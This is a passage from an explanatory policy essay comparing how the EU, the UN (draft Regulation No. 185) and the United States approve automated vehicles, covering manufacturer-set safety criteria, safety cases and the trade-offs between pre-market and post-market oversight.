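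The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the technology. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the rate of fatal crashes for American drivers. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars running ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to accumulate those hours, so a company seeking its first approval has to argue indirectly that its system meets the figure.

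The manufacturer must supply a description of the system and its safety concept, test results, evidence that its simulations are credible, and reports from vehicles in service. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and verifies the safety argument with spot checks and its own tests. If the authority is satisfied, then under the regulation the remaining risk is acceptable for putting the vehicle into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the vehicle's safety.

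The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, starting with cars that park themselves. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for testing these cars. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to, and many of the collision tests use an object of this size. The system must avoid all collisions with road users in its path, however small. If a manufacturer specified an object the height of a five-year-old, those tests would not show whether the car stops for a crawling baby. The authority can ask for extra tests, and in this case it clearly should.

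### The UN rules and the United States

The UN rules consist of two texts with similar technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others can choose to turn into national law.

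The binding text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Britain plans to use the regulation as one step towards approval, followed by authorisation from the minister.

The draft sets the standard of a competent and careful human driver "as a general concept". According to UN News, manufacturers must write a safety case and run an audited safety management system, and their vehicles must record safety-relevant data. An approval authority or assessor reviews the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global text does not prescribe a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted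 both texts, said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Companies may therefore have a lot of say in what "competent and careful" means. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it defines and applies the standard. The manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a reference driver, a list of good behaviours, or both, and no approach would count as better than another. This flexibility is useful while nobody knows which approach works best. But Car B might pass with a company that counts total casualties and fail with one that counts cyclists separately, and under mutual recognition other countries would then accept the approval given to the first company. GlobalAutoRegs reports that countries expect to vote on the guidance in March 2027.

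The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general federal standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA, the federal regulator, mostly acts after a car is on the road, as it did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. It has asked for public comments on the global template. A paper that NHTSA (2026) submitted to the UN group in October lists the safety case among its "potential chapters". This may indicate interest in requiring one, but it does not commit the agency to anything.

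In Europe, a manufacturer that cannot make a convincing case has to keep its car off the road, while under US federal law the car can usually stay on the road until someone finds a defect. The European approach is more likely to delay cars that would have saved lives, and the American one is more likely to let a dangerous car hurt people before the defect is found. The choice between them depends partly on how bad each mistake would be, as Rudner's argument implies, but also on what regulators can learn while they wait. Waymo could not have built its record on American roads if its cars had needed evidence from such driving before they were allowed to start.
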